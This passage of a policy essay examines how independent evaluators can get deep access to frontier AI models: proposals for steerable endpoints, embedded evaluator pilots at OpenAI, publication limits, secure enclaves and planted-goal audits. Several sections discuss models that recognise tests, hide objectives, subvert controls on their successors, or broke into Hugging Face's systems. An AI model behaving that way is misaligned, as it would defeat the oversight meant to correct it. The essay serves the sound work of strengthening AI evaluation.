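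The coding is weaker than the table of claims. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. They refer to four red rows, but their table has three: a group of AI Act articles on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. They give SB 53 and Article 55 the same access code, behavioural tests plus documents, yet colour SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it does.

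The different colours show a problem with the method. SB 53 explicitly requires transparency reports and incident reports, and a company can supply both. Seth and Sankarapu coded it red because they think those reports are meaningful only if the company can establish properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Their criticism is reasonable, but it concerns what the law would need to achieve its purpose, not what evidence it accepts. The single scale is also a problem, because it ranks documents above behavioural tests although neither kind of access includes the other.

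These objections do not affect their main conclusion, which does not depend on the colours. No instrument they examined gives independent evaluators routine access to a model's internals, and behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a company backs a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an edit to the model's activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would try to reproduce each result with a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the outcome either way. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The pilot covers only claims that a verifier can check with a set of test questions, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons".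 It would give useful practice with internal evidence, but it leaves out the claim their argument began with, that a model has no hidden objective.

### Steerable endpoints and equal access

Apollo Research and AVERI make more immediate demands. They argue that evaluators should assume models recognise tests and that this materially affects the results. They want evaluators to receive at least the model's raw written reasoning, its intermediate activations, versions of it with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the ability to fine-tune it.

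Apollo Research and AVERI also ask for *steerable endpoints*. An endpoint is an address where software sends requests to a model. A steerable one would let an outside evaluator suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness, as Anthropic did in its own steering experiments, while the weights stay on the company's servers. They would require this only of companies that use steering in their own safety tests.

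A steerable endpoint is an easy way for a company to let outsiders edit activations, but if it offers only one direction at one strength, an evaluator cannot tell whether extra misbehaviour comes from removing the belief or from damaging the model. It should offer random directions, a range of strengths and a way to apply the same edit to ordinary conversations. Evaluators should also be able to supply their own directions, because the company's may miss part of what the model represents.

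Their third demand is parity, meaning that external evaluators should have access equivalent to what the company's internal evaluators used, unless the company can show that they do not need it or that another method works as well. This makes the company justify any refusal, and it avoids asking for tools that do not exist. But under parity alone, a company that never examines its model's activations would not have to let anyone else do so, and a company that wanted to limit outside scrutiny could do less testing of its own. Parity therefore works best together with the minimum list.

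### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, the leading companies began to promise much closer access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same on 12 September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could matter. Outsiders have usually tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did it much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught the problem. A misaligned model might also do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether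 its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations to take part: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team has four questions:

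- Does training reward subversion?
- Can evaluations bring it out?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses its models internally?
- Would the model's reasoning about it be detectable?

Answering these questions requires much more than ordinary query access. The first concerns where a goal may have come from. The third is especially useful because records of internal use show what a model does when it has real work and may not be treating the task as a test.

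Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see the models' raw written reasoning, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can bring some of their own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

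The pilot's published terms do not mention editing activations, fine-tuning or repeating any training. As described, the pilot gives reviewers far richer records than outsiders normally see, but little more ability to intervene on the model than good query access does. This suits the pilot's purpose, since a reviewer can find a badly designed test by reading it and its transcripts. This access would not be enough to show that believing it is being tested causes a model to behave well.

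Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the partners are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

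The pilots improve on earlier practice in one way, by giving evaluators more time. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no company that gave external evaluators more than 20 business days. Six weeks is about 30 business days before subtracting holidays, and four months is more than 80.

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator may learn a lot from its access but be unable to show readers the evidence for its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could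 help other developers speed up too.

The assessment concerns the pace of research, but audits of a model's goals would face the same difficulty. METR's access was valuable because it allowed METR to conclude that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Yet outside readers cannot fully check the estimate, because they have only METR's judgement and a selection of the evidence, and Anthropic influenced that selection.

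Transluce's agreement has similar limits. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction keeps some of the evidence that matters most for loss of control out of the public report. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce can tell the public what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

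These rights help readers see what an evaluator could not test. Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no sign of a hidden goal. If readers also learn that OpenAI refused a request to edit activations, they know that the evaluator did not test the claim about the model's internals. Otherwise, they might assume that it had.

Companies also want time to respond before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems first. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if auditors find an apparent goal, a quick fix could remove only its visible signs, so their report should describe the model's behaviour before and after the fix.

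The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the standard requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

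Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 does too little to secure evaluators' independence. According to the paper, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to evaluation organisations can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This problem grows with deeper access, because an evaluator that depends on one company for rare data has more to lose by publishing an unwelcome result, even if it takes no money. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more than further disclosure requirements would.

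### Theft, cost and immature tools

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. With activations and gradients, an attacker might recover some of the model's parameters or even its weights. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, or leak the methods that got past a safety filter. People who work with several companies might accidentally carry trade secrets from one to another.

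Most of these risks depend on how the company provides access. De facto white-box access keeps the weights with the company. The company can also limit each account to what its user needs, make it expire automatically and log all its activity. Evaluators can work with especially sensitive documents in a room on the company's premises. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use such measures, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies.

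*Secure enclaves* offer stronger protection. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. In a typical design, an evaluation has four steps:

1. The company loads the encrypted model, and the evaluator loads the encrypted test.
2. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides can check.
3. The test runs inside the enclave.
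4. Only the results that both sides agreed to release come out.

With the enclave, the company keeps its weights secret, and the evaluator's questions cannot leak into future training. If the signed record also identifies the model, the evaluator can check that the company did not substitute a safer one. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments. AVERI worked on the pilot without payment. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI's Carly Tryens, who calls the enclave a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'" and urges policymakers to require deep, secure access.

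Enclaves are easiest to use for a fixed test that both sides can approve in advance. An investigation of a model's goals is less predictable, because one odd answer may make an auditor want to run a new experiment at once. If the company has to approve every new program, it can slow the investigation or learn what the auditor suspects. Model size also limits the use of enclaves. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller-scale edits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that running models above about 405 billion securely would take too much computing power. For the largest models, a monitored interface on the company's own servers is more practical, although evaluators have to trust those servers.

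A million dollars for an AAL-2 audit could be prohibitive for a small developer, but cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, which spend far more developing a frontier model. Staff time may be a tighter constraint than money, because the people who can arrange access safely are often building the next model. Shared standards would help by leaving less for developers and auditors to negotiate for each evaluation.

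The objection that white-box tools are immature is stronger. In AuditBench, they added little and sometimes made the auditing agent worse. A law that required every model to pass a particular interpretability test could give false confidence, and companies might train models to pass it. These are reasons not to treat the tools' results as proof, but they are poor reasons to refuse access, because outsiders can hardly learn how well the tools work on frontier models without trying them. White-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune a model with their own objective and edit its activations directly, which can be informative even when nobody fully understands the mechanism.

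### Making access useful

Companies have promised to give evaluators access, but *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises the remaining problem of how to make sure that the results are useful. The concern is real, because in the blind audits an auditing agent sometimes had the decisive evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Even with permission to inspect a model's activations or work on site, an evaluator has evidence about the model's goals only after stating a claim, choosing a test that could show the claim to be false, and reporting how often that test gives the right answer when the answer is already known.

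A company that hosts evaluators could include a few models with planted goals among those it asks them to examine, and have somebody outside the evaluation team keep the record of which models have them. If the evaluators found most of the planted goals and raised few false alarms on models without them, their failure to find a hidden goal in the real model would be stronger evidence that it has none. Readers should still be cautious, because good results on planted goals would not settle the question. If the evaluators missed most of the planted goals, readers would know to give their failure to find one in the real model little weight, however deep the access had been.
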